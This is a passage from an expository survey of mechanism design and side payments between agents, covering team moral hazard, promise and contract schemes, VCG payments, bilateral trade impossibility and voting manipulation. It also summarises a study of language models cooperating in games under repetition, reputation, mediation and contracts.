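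Promises that the principal never has to pay can also settle which of several good equilibria the agents play. In an example from Monderer and Tennenholtz, two agents each choose a fast or a slow machine. The fast machine is worth 6 to an agent using it alone and the slow one is worth 4, but sharing a machine halves its value to each. Both agents do better on separate machines, but both want the fast one. The principal promises to pay agent 1 10 if both choose fast, and agent 2 10 if both choose slow. Choosing fast is then a dominant strategy for agent 1, and choosing slow is dominant for agent 2, so they use different machines and the principal again pays nothing.

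A principal that expects to pay nothing still needs enough money to cover its promises. If one stag hunter misunderstands the offer and hunts hare, the principal owes the other 3.5, and hunters who doubt that it could pay have no reason to change their behaviour. The principal must also be able to observe whatever the promised payments depend on. If the desired equilibrium requires agents to randomise, the principal must observe their probabilities as well as their actions. Monderer and Tennenholtz consider this realistic for a system administrator who runs users' programs and can read their code. For other cases, they describe a separate device that does not require observing the probabilities.

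The formula covers a single outcome, but a principal may be willing to accept any outcome in a set, which can be cheaper. In matching pennies, one player wants the coins to match and the other wants them to differ. Somebody always wants to deviate, so every single outcome costs the principal something, while accepting all four costs nothing. However, Chen, Haydn and colleagues (2022) prove in *Game Implementation* that finding the cheapest promises for a set is NP-hard, even with two players and a budget of zero, so there is probably no method that is fast on all large games. An earlier hardness proof by Monderer and Tennenholtz contained an error. According to Chen and colleagues, the main difficulty is deciding which acceptable action should dominate each unwanted one. The problem remains hard when many players have only two actions each and each player's payoff depends on just three others.

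### Why a team cannot share out exactly what it makes

K-implementation assumes that the principal can see each agent's action, but in a team the principal may see only the joint result. *Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom, 1982) showed that this causes a problem for any group that divides its whole output among its members.

Suppose two workers choose efforts e₁ and e₂. Their output is worth e₁ + e₂, and each worker bears a cost of e²/2 for effort e. Welfare, the value of output minus the total cost of effort, is highest when each effort is 1. Output is then 2, the efforts cost 1 in total, and welfare is 1. If the workers share output equally, each receives only half of what an extra unit of effort produces, so each chooses an effort of 1/2. Output falls to 1, the efforts cost 0.25, and welfare is 0.75. The loss grows quickly with the size of the team. Ten workers with equal shares each choose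 an effort of 1/10, and welfare is 0.95 instead of the possible 5.

A cleverer division of the output does not help. Let s₁(x) and s₂(x) be any rule that divides output x completely, so that s₁(x) + s₂(x) = x, and suppose that efforts of 1 were an equilibrium. If worker 1 reduces its effort by a small amount ε, output falls to 2 − ε and the worker saves

1/2 − (1 − ε)²/2 = ε − ε²/2.

To deter this, worker 1's pay must fall by at least as much. But the same drop in output could have come from worker 2, and the rule depends only on output, so worker 2's pay must also fall by at least ε − ε²/2. Their total pay must therefore fall by at least 2ε − ε². But the rule pays out exactly what the team makes, so total pay falls by only ε, which is too little whenever ε is below 1. With ε = 0.1, for example, each worker would have to lose at least 0.095, or 0.19 between them, but their total pay falls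 by only 0.1. So efforts of 1 cannot be an equilibrium.

Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, gives the general version of this argument, for any number of workers, any smooth output function that rises with effort at a constant or falling rate, and smooth effort costs that rise at a constant or rising rate. He also points out a gap in a popular shorter proof, which compares slopes. Efficiency requires each worker to receive the full value of an extra unit of output, but the workers' shares of that unit can only add up to one. This proof is correct for smooth rules, but it doesn't rule out bonuses that jump at a target.

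### The outsider who absorbs the difference

The argument fails if the workers' pay does not have to add up to output. Suppose an outsider pays each worker the team's whole output minus a fixed fee of 1. Each worker now receives the full value of its own effort and chooses an effort of 1 whatever the other does. Output is 2, each worker is paid 1, and the outsider breaks even. If output is only 1.5, each worker gets 0.5 and the outsider keeps the other 0.5. This is a team reward like those used in a collective of learning programs, except that somebody has to fund it when output exceeds 2.

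Border describes a simpler scheme, in which each worker receives a fixed bonus if output reaches the efficient level and nothing otherwise. With a bonus of 1 each for an output of 2, efforts of 1 are an equilibrium, since that effort costs each worker only 0.5. Both workers doing nothing is also an equilibrium, because reaching the target alone takes an effort of 2, which costs 2 and earns a bonus of 1. Efforts of 1.4 and 0.6 are another, with a welfare of 0.84. Paying each worker the whole output minus a fee avoids the inefficient equilibria, but each worker must be able to pay the outsider 1 if the team produces nothing.

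Holmstrom concluded that the principal has a role in running payment schemes whose budgets do not balance, separate from supervising anyone. He suggested that this gives firms whose owners and workers are partly separate an advantage over partnerships that divide everything among their members.

But the outsider gains when the team fails. In the example, it collects 2 − x, so it wants output x to be low. It could offer worker 1 a secret payment of 0.75 to do nothing. Output then falls to 1, and the outsider collects 1 and keeps 0.25 after the bribe. Worker 1 loses 1 in pay but saves 0.5 in effort and receives the bribe, so it also gains 0.25. Worker 2 loses 1 despite doing its work. Mukesh Eswaran and Ashok Kotwal raised this objection in 1984. It matters less when the outsider has a reputation to protect, but then the scheme depends on that reputation as well as on the payment rule.

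Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, found that Holmstrom's remedy does not generally work when agents are risk-averse, but that risk aversion can make a balanced scheme possible. What he calls a "massacre" contract punishes all but one member when output is low and gives the spared member what the others lose, so nothing leaves the team. If the spared member is chosen at random, a risk-averse member fears the likely punishment more than it values the small chance of a windfall. This can produce efficient effort in a wider range of cases than any other balanced contract, although few teams would want to sign a massacre contract.

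The impossibility also depends on the principal observing only output. *How to share it out* (2017) shows that a team can divide its entire output and still get efficient effort if it can also base pay on another signal, such as an imperfect ranking of its members' efforts. For instance, suppose a ranking puts worker 1 first with probability 1/2 + (e₁ − e₂)/4. The two workers share output equally, and the lower-ranked one then pays 1 to the other. An extra unit of effort earns a worker 1/2 from its share of output and another 1/2 from its better chance of ranking first. Together these equal the full value of the extra output, so both workers choose an effort of 1. But the higher-ranked worker ends up with the whole output of 2 and the other with nothing, even though they worked equally hard.

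### Payments that agents promise each other

Agents may be able to arrange payments without a principal. Charness, Frechette and Qin (2005) recall Ronald Coase's example of a rancher whose cattle stray onto a farmer's land. Even if the law allows this, the farmer can pay the rancher to prevent it, and will do so whenever the damage exceeds the cost of prevention. Coase argued that clear property rights, full information and costless bargaining lead to the efficient outcome whoever is legally responsible.

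In 1994 Hal Varian turned this idea into a two-stage procedure, the compensation mechanism. Each agent first announces a binding amount that it will pay the other for cooperating, and then they play the game. In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose both announce 2. If both cooperate, the payments cancel and each gets 3. An agent that defects on a cooperator gets 5 but pays 2, so it also ends up with 3, and an agent that cooperates with a defector gets 2 instead of 0. Cooperation is now at least as good as defection whatever the other agent does. Neither agent wants to announce less, because the other would then defect and leave it with 2. An outside principal had to pay 4 for the same result, but here the agents pay each other.

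In some dilemmas, mutual defection remains an equilibrium even when agents can promise payments. If mutual defection paid 2.5 each instead of 1, a promise of 2 would still make cooperation a best response to cooperation, but an agent facing a defector would get 2.5 by defecting and only 2 by cooperating. The agents would then have a coordination problem like the stag hunt. The experiment in *Endogenous Transfers in the Prisoner’s Dilemma Game* used asymmetric dilemmas of this kind, so the theory did not predict what people would do. Cooperation was much more common when players could promise payments than when they could not. It was most likely when the two promises were identical, and more likely when the payments brought the players' final payoffs closer together than when they pushed them apart. Fairness may have helped the players choose between the equilibria. The researchers note that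 firms could use the same mechanism to collude.

Varian's result depends on which promises the agents are allowed to make. *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (Jackson and Wilkie, 2000) lets each agent promise any payment for any combination of actions, including its own. Promises are public, binding and free to make, and everybody knows all the payoffs, so the usual obstacles to bargaining are absent. Yet the outcome is often inefficient, because each agent uses its promises to change the game in its own favour.

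In the dilemma where both agents have promised 2 for cooperation and each expects 3, either agent can do better by changing its promises. Suppose Row promises to hand back whatever Column pays it for cooperating, which cancels Column's offer, and to pay Column 1.1 instead of 2 for cooperating. Row then defects. Column gets 1.1 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so it cooperates. Row ends up with 5 − 1.1 = 3.9 and Column with 1.1, and welfare falls from 6 to 5.

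Jackson and Wilkie turn this into a test for two-player games. An agent's solo payoff is the most it could secure if it alone could make promises and the agents then played the equilibrium that was worst for it. An outcome can result from definite (not randomised) promises only if each agent gets at least its solo payoff, since otherwise an agent could cancel the other's promises and substitute its own. In the dilemma, each solo payoff is 4, the limit of Row's payoff from its manoeuvre as the payment to Column approaches 1. The solo payoffs add up to 8, but no outcome gives the two agents more than 6 in total. So no pair of definite promises leads to stable cooperation, and agents in equilibrium have to randomise over what they promise.

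The stag hunt passes the test. If only one hunter could make promises, that hunter could promise the other 3.5 for hunting stag unaccompanied, as the principal did, and so secure a payoff of 4. Both solo payoffs are therefore 4, which is what each hunter receives when they hunt stag together. The stag equilibrium survives, but the hare equilibrium does not, because it pays only 3. Unrestricted promises therefore help in only one of these two games. They can also do harm. Jackson and Wilkie give an example in which the efficient outcome was an equilibrium before the agents could make promises but not afterwards. They warn designers in general that agents who can contract with each other may undo a game that a principal has carefully built.

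*Alternate contracts for side payments* finds that letting two players take turns making offers supports more efficient equilibria of a certain type than having them make offers at the same time.

### Contracts that every agent must accept

An agent would refuse the manoeuvre above if it could. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies contracts that one agent proposes and any other can veto. In the prisoner's dilemma, one agent might propose that a lone defector pay the cooperator 2.5. A lone defector then gets 2.5 instead of 5, and a lone cooperator gets 2.5 instead of 0, so cooperation is dominant. Without the contract, both agents would defect and get 1, so they both accept it, cooperate and get 3.

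Christoffersen and colleagues prove that, under this arrangement, every subgame-perfect equilibrium maximises total welfare if the agents can see the full state of the game and the range of possible contracts is wide enough. (An equilibrium is subgame-perfect if the agents' plans are still best responses at every later point in the game, which rules out empty threats.) However, the proposer keeps the whole gain. It can add a signing fee of 2, which leaves it with 5 and the other agent with 1, the same as the other agent would get without the contract. Christoffersen and colleagues consider this harmless for a fleet of robots that needs to coordinate but plainly unfair in other settings. They also trained learning programs to propose and accept contracts in several simulated worlds, including versions of Clean Up and Harvest. With a training method designed for the purpose, the programs came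 close to the rewards of a single central controller and sometimes exceeded them, because the controller was also still learning.

Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments*, obtain a similar result without a veto over individual promises. Agents make binding promises in rounds, each promising at most a small fixed amount per round. The rounds continue as long as everyone agrees, and then the agents play the game with the promises made so far.

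In one example, both agents playing A gives (0, 0), both playing B gives (10, −3), and any mismatch gives −2 to each. Playing B together yields the highest total, 7, but agent 2 will not agree to lose 3. Agent 1 therefore promises agent 2 one more unit for that outcome in each of six rounds, which brings the payoffs to (4, 3). If either agent deviates during these rounds, both stop and play A. This threat works because each round's promise is capped at 1 unit. An agent that leaves A while the other plays A loses 2, which a single round's promise cannot offset, so both playing A is still an equilibrium after any deviation.

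In the prisoner's dilemma, payments for cooperating would eventually stop mutual defection from being an equilibrium, and the agents need that equilibrium as a threat. They can instead promise to destroy some of their own payoff, which the rules also allow. Suppose that in each round, each agent promises to destroy another 0.5 if it is the only defector. After five rounds a lone defector gets 2.5, so neither agent wants to defect on a cooperator. A lone cooperator still gets 0, so mutual defection remains available as a punishment throughout and is still an equilibrium at the end.

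Geffner and colleagues prove that, apart from some degenerate cases, their procedure can reach any division of the maximum welfare that makes everyone better off than in some equilibrium of the original game. They acknowledge that agents may still not reach such an outcome, because the agents have to find the right sequence of promises and agree on how to split the gain, and the bargaining stage may add inefficient equilibria of its own. The researchers expect agents with aligned interests to avoid these equilibria, which is plausible for two people who can talk but less certain for programs that learn by trial and error.

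In *Preplay Losing Contracts*, Fligler (2026) uses no payments between agents. Each agent agrees to forfeit something if it defects, and nobody receives the forfeit. Like the fine in the prisoner's dilemma, the forfeit must exceed the largest gain from defecting, but here the agents impose it on themselves. If the contract takes effect only when everyone has signed, signing is never worse than refusing and is better when the others sign. The agreement also withstands groups that plan to defect together, provided mutual cooperation gives the highest total payoff. Somebody must still enforce the contract, and an enforcer who keeps the forfeits has the same reason to want defections as Holmstrom's outsider.

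### Language models under four mechanisms

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these arrangements by having language models play games under them. The researchers used six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen3 model, and Gemini 3 Flash both with and without step-by-step reasoning. They told each model to maximise its own points.

The models played four dilemmas.

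- In a prisoner's dilemma, cooperating cost a player 1 and gave the other 2.
- In a three-player public goods game, the players' contributions grew by half and everyone shared the result equally.
- In a trust game, one player decided whether to invest while the other decided whether to share the returns.
- In the traveller's dilemma, two players each named a price from 2 to 5. Both received the lower price, plus 2 for whoever named it and minus 2 for the other, so that each wanted to undercut the other slightly.

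Tewolde and colleagues added four kinds of mechanism. Under repetition, the same players met again with a probability of 80% after each round and saw the last three rounds. That probability is easily high enough to sustain cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 5, 1 and 0. If each player cooperates until the other defects and then defects forever, cooperating throughout has an expected payoff of 15, while defecting at once has an expected payoff of 5 + 4 = 9. Under reputation, players changed partners every round and saw the new partner's record. One version also showed them the records of that partner's earlier partners.

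Under mediation, a player could let a third party choose its action according to a published plan. A good plan for the prisoner's dilemma is to cooperate for both players if both delegate, and to defect on behalf of a player who delegates alone. Delegating is then never worse than defecting, and no payments are needed. Under contracts, players could agree on payments that depended on their actions. Each model had to design and propose a mediator or contract. The players then voted for all the proposals they approved of, and the winning proposal applied to the game.

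The results below are averaged over the four dilemmas, on a scale where 0% is the payoff from universal defection and 100% is the payoff from full cooperation. The last column shows results from a simulated population in which better-scoring models became more common over 1,000 steps.

| Mechanism | All six models equally common | After selection for high scores |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
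| Reputation, with partners' partners | 23% | not measured |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 32% | not measured |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

Without a mechanism, every model except GPT-4o defected almost all the time. The researchers had told the models to maximise their own points in a single game, so defecting was the correct choice and isn't evidence that the models are uncooperative by character. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games, and selection removed it from the population. With repetition, mediation or contracts, selection instead raised cooperation close to its maximum.

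The large differences between mechanisms are surprising because, in theory, all four can support full cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues prove that each can do so in a subgame-perfect equilibrium, provided that reputation has the fuller records and that both repetition and reputation have a high enough chance of another round. However, always defecting and rejecting any contract is also an equilibrium under every mechanism. The experiment measures how often these particular models achieved the cooperation that the theory shows is possible.

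Reputation did worst because the models cooperated less with a partner who had cooperated in the previous round than with one who had no record. Giving them more information about past partners made results worse, and so did raising the chance of future rounds, which should have encouraged cooperation.

Contracts did well partly because one good proposal was enough for everybody. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts made cooperation at least weakly dominant. The trust game was harder, and most models succeeded only 50% to 67% of the time. Mediation did worse mainly because GPT-4o and the Qwen model often failed to delegate even when it was in their interest. The gains from contracts also varied by model. Gemini without reasoning averaged 114%, more than it would have earned from full cooperation alone, while Claude averaged 56% and GPT-4o 45%.

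Tewolde and colleagues also ran a stag hunt as a check. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 regularly failed to hunt the stag without a mechanism. Every mechanism except contracts solved this for GPT-4o and the Qwen model, possibly because a contract was more complicated than the problem itself.

The study included more than 50,000 decisions, but only three repetitions of each combination of models, game and mechanism, so the averages are more reliable than the result for any single combination. All six models date from 2025 or earlier. The games are small and mostly famous, and the models did best on the most famous one, the prisoner's dilemma. The models were also given payoff tables, which agents negotiating a real supply contract would not have.

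### When more cooperation is not worth its cost

So far we have assumed that payments transfer money without losing any. In practice, raising the money and running the scheme cost something. Suppose every unit the principal pays out wastes a further λ. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation costs 4 to implement and is worth 6 − 4λ after the waste. Having just one agent cooperate costs 1 and is worth 5 − λ. If λ is above 1/3, the principal should aim for just one cooperator.

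*Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment* (Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in populations whose members tend to copy whoever is doing better. In one of the games, each cooperator pays a cost c to give a partner a benefit b. An institution spends θ on each cooperator, who receives a fraction a of it. Each cooperator therefore adds (b − c) − (1 − a)θ to welfare.

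With b = 2, c = 1 and a population of 100, cooperators do as well as defectors once they each receive about 1.02. If 80% of the spending arrives, the institution must spend about 1.28 per cooperator. About 0.26 of that is wasted, so each cooperator still adds about 0.74. If only half arrives, the institution must spend 2.04 per cooperator and wastes 1.02, which is more than the gain of 1 from each cooperator. The population would then be slightly better off if everyone defected and the institution did nothing. Yet larger rewards always make cooperation more frequent in this model, so an institution that only maximised cooperation would keep raising them.

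Nguyen and colleagues prove that the best reward for welfare is either zero or close to the level at which cooperators and defectors do equally well, and that it gets closer to that level as members become more inclined to copy success. But their measure adds up welfare only while the population contains both cooperators and defectors. A population stays mixed longer when the two types do equally well, so the measure favours that level. The exact optimum may therefore depend on this choice of measure, though the waste per cooperator does not.

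They also find that rewards usually beat punishments, because a reward returns part of the spending to somebody, while a punishment uses up both the institution's money and the defector's payoff. In a population of 100, when rewards and punishments are equally effective per unit spent, rewards give higher welfare as long as at least about 9% of the spending takes effect. The credible fine discussed earlier costs nothing because players work out in advance that defecting will not pay, so they never incur it. Members of these populations keep trying defection and copying one another, so the institution has to punish repeatedly.

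## Mechanism design when agents hold private information

A principal that does not know what its agents want can ask them, but they may lie when their answers affect what they receive. Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies how to design rules under which agents gain nothing by lying.

Myerson (2007), in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, illustrates the problem with a seller and a buyer who use a mediator. The object is worth either 0 or 80 to the seller and either 20 or 100 to the buyer. Each trader knows its own value and considers the other's two values equally likely. The mediator asks both for their values, recommends a trade if the buyer's is higher, and sets the price halfway between them. If the buyer is honest, an honest seller with a value of 0 sells at 10 or 50, for an average gain of 30. By claiming 80, the seller loses the sale to the buyer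 with a value of 20 but sells to the buyer with a value of 100 at 90, for an average gain of 45. A buyer with a value of 100 has the same reason to claim 20. If both lie, they do not trade, even though they are the pair with the most to gain from trading.

An agent's private information is its type, which here is its value for the object. In a direct mechanism, each agent simply reports a type, and the principal announces in advance which outcome x and which transfers t will follow from each combination of reports. An agent i of type θᵢ that reports r gets

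vᵢ(x(r, θ₋ᵢ), θᵢ) + tᵢ(r, θ₋ᵢ),

where θ₋ᵢ stands for the others' reports. The mechanism is incentive compatible if reporting r = θᵢ is optimal for every type. In the strong version, honesty is a dominant strategy. In the weaker, Bayesian version, honesty only has to be optimal on average, given the agent's beliefs about the others' types and provided that the others are honest. A mechanism satisfies voluntary participation if every agent, knowing its own type but not the others', expects at least as much from taking part as from staying out.

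Myerson's mediator can make honesty optimal by giving up some trades. An eager trader is a seller with a value of 0 or a buyer with a value of 100. When both traders are eager, they trade at 50. When only one is, they trade with probability 5/6, at a price that leaves the eager trader a gain of 20. An eager seller expects to gain 33.3 whether honest or lying, so honesty is optimal. One in nine worthwhile trades fails, but Myerson shows that 5/6 is the highest probability possible in a plan of this form.

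### The revelation principle

The revelation principle lets a designer find the best achievable outcome without checking every possible procedure, such as sealed bids or several rounds of haggling. If agents reach an outcome in an equilibrium of any procedure, they can also reach it in a direct mechanism, where they report their private information and honest reporting is an equilibrium.

To prove this, suppose that in some equilibrium an agent of type θ sends the message m(θ). The principal replaces the procedure with a direct mechanism, in which agents report their types and the principal applies the original procedure to the messages those types would have sent. An agent of type θ that reports θ′ now gets what it would have got by sending m(θ′). But in the original equilibrium it did at least as well by sending m(θ), so it cannot gain by lying. If agents also take hidden actions, the mediator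 recommends the action each would have taken, and the same argument shows that obeying is optimal.

The revelation principle assumes that the principal can commit to its rules. A buyer who admits to a value of 100, for example, must trust the mediator not to propose a price of 99. The principle also assumes that agents can report their types in full, at no cost and in confidence. Myerson notes that if the eager seller learned that the buyer was eager before reporting, it would claim a value of 80, because that would bring it about 67 (5/6 × 80), while honesty would bring only 50. Finally, the principle assumes a single principal. Attar, Campioni and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping the Agents in the Dark*, show that when several principals compete, one can gain by telling different agents different things about its rules, and that this supports outcomes that standard mechanisms cannot.

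Honest reporting may also be only one of several equilibria. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007) describes a common trading procedure that has infinitely many equilibria, with welfare ranging from the best achievable to zero. In 1977 Eric Maskin showed which goals a principal can achieve in every equilibrium when the agents know one another's preferences. The main condition is that if the principal would choose an outcome, it must still choose that outcome after any change in preferences that doesn't lower the outcome relative to any other in anyone's ranking.

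### Paying each agent what the others report

*Incentives in Teams* (Groves, 1973) considers a company whose head divides a scarce resource among divisions using information from their managers. If each manager keeps the division's profit, a manager may get more of the resource, and more profit, by reporting falsely. The head could instead pay managers only for making the right decisions, but would then have to know what those decisions were. Groves's solution needs only the managers' reports.

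Let v̂ⱼ be agent j's reported value for each outcome. The principal chooses the outcome x* with the highest total reported value and pays agent i

tᵢ = Σⱼ≠ᵢ v̂ⱼ(x*) − hᵢ,

where hᵢ is any amount that agent i's own report cannot influence. The agent's payoff is therefore

vᵢ(x*) + Σⱼ≠ᵢ v̂ⱼ(x*) − hᵢ.

An agent's report affects its payoff only through the choice of x*. If the agent reports honestly, the principal picks the outcome that maximizes vᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ v̂ⱼ, which is what the agent wants. Lying can't get it a better outcome, even if the others lie. When everyone is honest, each agent's objective is total welfare minus a constant, as under a team reward.

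Groves proved only that honest reporting is an equilibrium in his model of a company. Holmstrom (1979) credits the proof that honesty is a dominant strategy to a later paper by Groves and Loeb. The argument requires that payoffs can be added up in money and that agents know their own values. If an agent's value depends on other agents' information, the mechanism needs a different design.

In the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) version, hᵢ is the highest total value the others could have reached without agent i. Each agent then pays the amount by which its presence lowers the others' total value. Garrido-Merchán gives an example with two items, A and B, and three bidders. Bidder 1 values A at 6, bidder 2 values B at 5, and bidder 3 values the pair at 9 but either item alone at 0. The best allocation gives A to bidder 1 and B to bidder 2, for a welfare of 11.

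| Bidder | Others' best total without it | Others' total as things are | Payment | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 9 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 11 | 11 | 0 | 0 |

Bidder 1 pays 4 for any report above 4, so it gains nothing by exaggerating. If it reports less than 4, it loses an item worth 6 that it could have bought for 4.

The payoffs in the last column, 11 − 9, 11 − 9 and 11 − 11, are welfare with the bidder minus welfare without it. This is a difference reward in which the action is the bidder's report and the default is not taking part. To compute welfare without a bidder, the principal must use the reports to reallocate the items among the others. If it left the others with what they already had, every payment would be zero, and bidder 3 could claim a value of 20 and get both items for free.

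*IEMAS* (2026) uses VCG payments to match clients' tasks with AI agents. An honest client's payoff is total welfare minus what welfare would be without that client. The proof that honesty is a client's best strategy relies on an algorithm that finds the optimal matching, because a client might gain by lying if the matching were only approximately optimal.

### Who covers the shortfall

VCG payments rarely balance the budget. Suppose three farmers value a drainage system at 50, 40 and 30, and it costs 90. Building it is efficient because the total value is 120. In the version that the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences describes for public projects, each farmer pays the cost minus the total value the others report. The farmers therefore pay 20, 10 and 0, and the remaining 60 must come from outside the group.

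A different choice of hᵢ cannot solve this in general. *Characterization of Satisfactory Mechanisms for the Revelation of Preferences for Public Goods* (Laffont and Green, 1977) proved that Groves transfers are the only ones that make honesty a dominant strategy and the outcome efficient. The proof assumed that agents might have any preferences, but Holmstrom extended the result to narrower sets of preferences with no gaps, such as all values between two limits.

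A small example shows why the budget then fails to balance. Two neighbours are deciding whether to fell a tree, and felling it is worth between −1 and 2 to each. Let S be their total value if they fell the tree and 0 if they do not. Under Groves transfers, the neighbours together receive S − h₁ − h₂, so a balanced budget requires h₁ + h₂ = S for every pair of values. S is 4 if both values are 2 and 0 if both are −1, so h₁ + h₂ must add up to 4 across these two cases. If one value is 2 and the other −1, S is 1 whichever neighbour has the higher value, so h₁ + h₂ must add up to 2 across those two cases. But h₁ depends only on neighbour 2's value and h₂ only on neighbour 1's, so both totals are sums of the same four numbers and cannot be different.

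An outsider can absorb the difference, as in Holmstrom's later work on teams, or the principal can settle for Bayesian incentive compatibility. In 1979 Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet published a scheme that pays each agent the average value its report brings to the others, who fund the payment. Suppose each neighbour's value is 2 or −1 with equal probability. A neighbour who reports 2 gets the tree felled for certain, which is worth 0.5 to the other on average. One who reports −1 gets it felled only when the other's value is 2, which is worth 1 to the other on average. Each neighbour receives the amount set by its own report and pays the amount set by the other's, so the budget balances, and honesty is optimal on average.

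But a neighbour with a value of −1 expects to lose 0.5 from the felling, receive 1 and pay 0.75, for a net loss of 0.25. This neighbour would rather stay out and keep the tree. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences cites a proof by George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite that when participation is voluntary, so that everyone must consent, the chance of funding a public project tends to zero as the group grows. The Academy suggests that French villages drained their marshes long after English ones partly because the French villages required unanimity.

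### Trade between a buyer and a seller

Voluntary participation is also a problem when two people trade one object. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no mechanism can guarantee that they trade whenever the buyer values the object more than the seller does, if participation is voluntary and nobody outside adds money. The revelation principle extends this result to every form of bargaining.

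Suppose the buyer's value v and the seller's value w are both uniform between 0 and 1. Under Groves transfers that keep both traders willing to participate, the buyer pays w and the seller receives v. A subsidy must cover the shortfall, v − w, which equals the whole gain from the trade and averages 1/6. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that no efficient mechanism can work with a smaller average subsidy.

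Without a subsidy, the traders do best by trading only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. The gap d between the values has density 1 − d, so the expected gain is the integral of d(1 − d) from the smallest gap at which they trade, here 1/4, to 1.

| Rule | Smallest gap that leads to a trade | Expected gain from trade |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient, with a subsidy of 1/6 | 0 | 1/6 ≈ 0.167 |
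| Best without a subsidy | 1/4 | 9/64 ≈ 0.141 |
| Most profitable for a broker | 1/2 | 1/12 ≈ 0.083 |

About 44% of worthwhile trades fail under the best unsubsidised rule, but they are the least valuable ones, so only 16% of the possible gain is lost. Traders can achieve this result if each names a price and they trade at the midpoint whenever the buyer's price is higher. In one equilibrium, a seller with value w asks 2w/3 + 1/4 and a buyer with value v offers 2v/3 + 1/12 whenever a trade is possible. If the seller's value is 0.5 and the buyer's is 0.7, the seller asks 0.583 and the buyer offers 0.55, so they miss a gain of 0.2. A profit-seeking broker who controls the trade restricts it further, and only half of the possible gain is achieved.

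The theorem has several premises that a designer might be able to change:

- **Values can lie anywhere in two overlapping ranges.** If the seller's value is 1 or 4 and the buyer's is 0 or 3, a fixed price of 2 is efficient.
- **One party owns the whole object.** Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer (1987), in *Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently*, show that joint owners can trade efficiently if nobody's share is too large.
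- **Money is worth the same to a trader whatever else it has.** Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, find that efficient trade can be possible without this assumption.
- **The traders already know their values when they decide whether to take part.** Contracts signed before types are known avoid the problem.

### Choosing without payments

Transfers let the principal learn how strongly an agent prefers one outcome to another. Without transfers, the principal can usually use only the agents' rankings. Suppose two voters rank three options A, B, C, two rank them B, A, C, and the fifth ranks them C, B, A. Each voter votes for one option, and A wins ties. If everyone votes honestly, A wins, which is the fifth voter's least favourite option. The fifth voter does better by voting for B, which then wins.

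Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that this weakness is general. If at least three outcomes are possible and voters may have any ranking, the only deterministic rule that makes honesty dominant is dictatorship, where one voter always gets their favourite. Again, relaxing the premises allows other rules. Majority voting between two options gives no reason to lie. When people vote on a temperature and each wants it as close as possible to their own ideal, choosing the median also gives no reason to lie, because a false report can only move the median away from that voter's ideal. Drawing one ballot at random makes honesty optimal too, though it can select an option that nearly everyone dislikes.

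The theorem also matters when agents vote on what the principal should pursue. In *Position*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) propose a system in which participants in a simulated economy choose the principal's objective, and the principal then sets the rules. They allow for dishonest votes and leave incentive compatibility to future work. Their apple-picking example offers only two objectives, total output and equality, so honest voting would be optimal in a single round under simple majority rule. With a third objective, honest voting would no longer be guaranteed to be optimal unless the voters' preferences were restricted.

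### Collusion

Dominant-strategy mechanisms prevent agents from gaining by lying alone, but a group can still gain by lying together. In the auction for items A and B, suppose bidders 1 and 2 both report 9. The other bidders' combined reported value from the allocation is then 9 with or without bidder 1, so bidder 1 pays nothing. The same is true of bidder 2, and revenue falls from 7 to 0. Each bidder's exaggeration removes the other's payment but doesn't change its own, so neither gains by returning to honesty and the agreement needs no enforcement.

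Here the items still go to the right bidders. But if bidder 3 valued the pair at 15, bidders 1 and 2 could each report 15, win both items and pay nothing, reducing welfare from 15 to 11. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences also mentions tacit collusion in real auctions, including the British electricity market, where bidders bid aggressively for any quantity below their expected share to deter others from trying to take more.

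### When the principal wrote the agents' objectives

A principal that assigns its agents' objectives avoids many of these difficulties. It does not have to ask what the agents want. If it makes Groves transfers in reward points, it can create as many as it needs, so it has no budget to balance. Programs also have no right to refuse to participate. Groves remarked that a team whose members share one goal has no incentive problem.

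The difficulties return when the agents act for people. Suppose a platform gives the buyer and the seller each a trading program written to get its user the best deal. The platform knows both programs' objectives but not what the object is worth to either user. The programs cannot raise the expected gain above 9/64, because the revelation principle covers bargaining through programs as it does any other procedure. The bound holds as long as the users can walk away, can decide what to tell their programs, and receive no subsidy.

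Users may also mislead their own programs. *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* (2026) cites work by Yoav Kolumbus and Noam Nisan on users' incentives to manipulate the learning agents that act for them. The principal may not have written the agent's objective. *Welfare-Opaque Income* (2026) considers a government that taxes people whose AI agents earn them income. The government cannot observe a person's productivity or the rule by which the agent turns that person's preferences into actions. An agent may misunderstand its user, or it may understand the user perfectly but still give weight to the interests of the platform that supplied it.

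A language model's apparent preferences can also change with its prompt. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) concludes that VCG fails for such agents, because some assignment of prompts makes honest reporting worse than lying. The Groves argument holds for any valuation that stays the same between the report and the outcome, so the failure must come from a change in between. For example, an agent might report a value of 10 under one prompt, pay 7, and then value the result at 4 under another. If the payoff that counts is a user's, and the user's value is stable, reporting it honestly is still optimal. The objection is therefore strongest when the principal aims to satisfy the model's own stated preferences.

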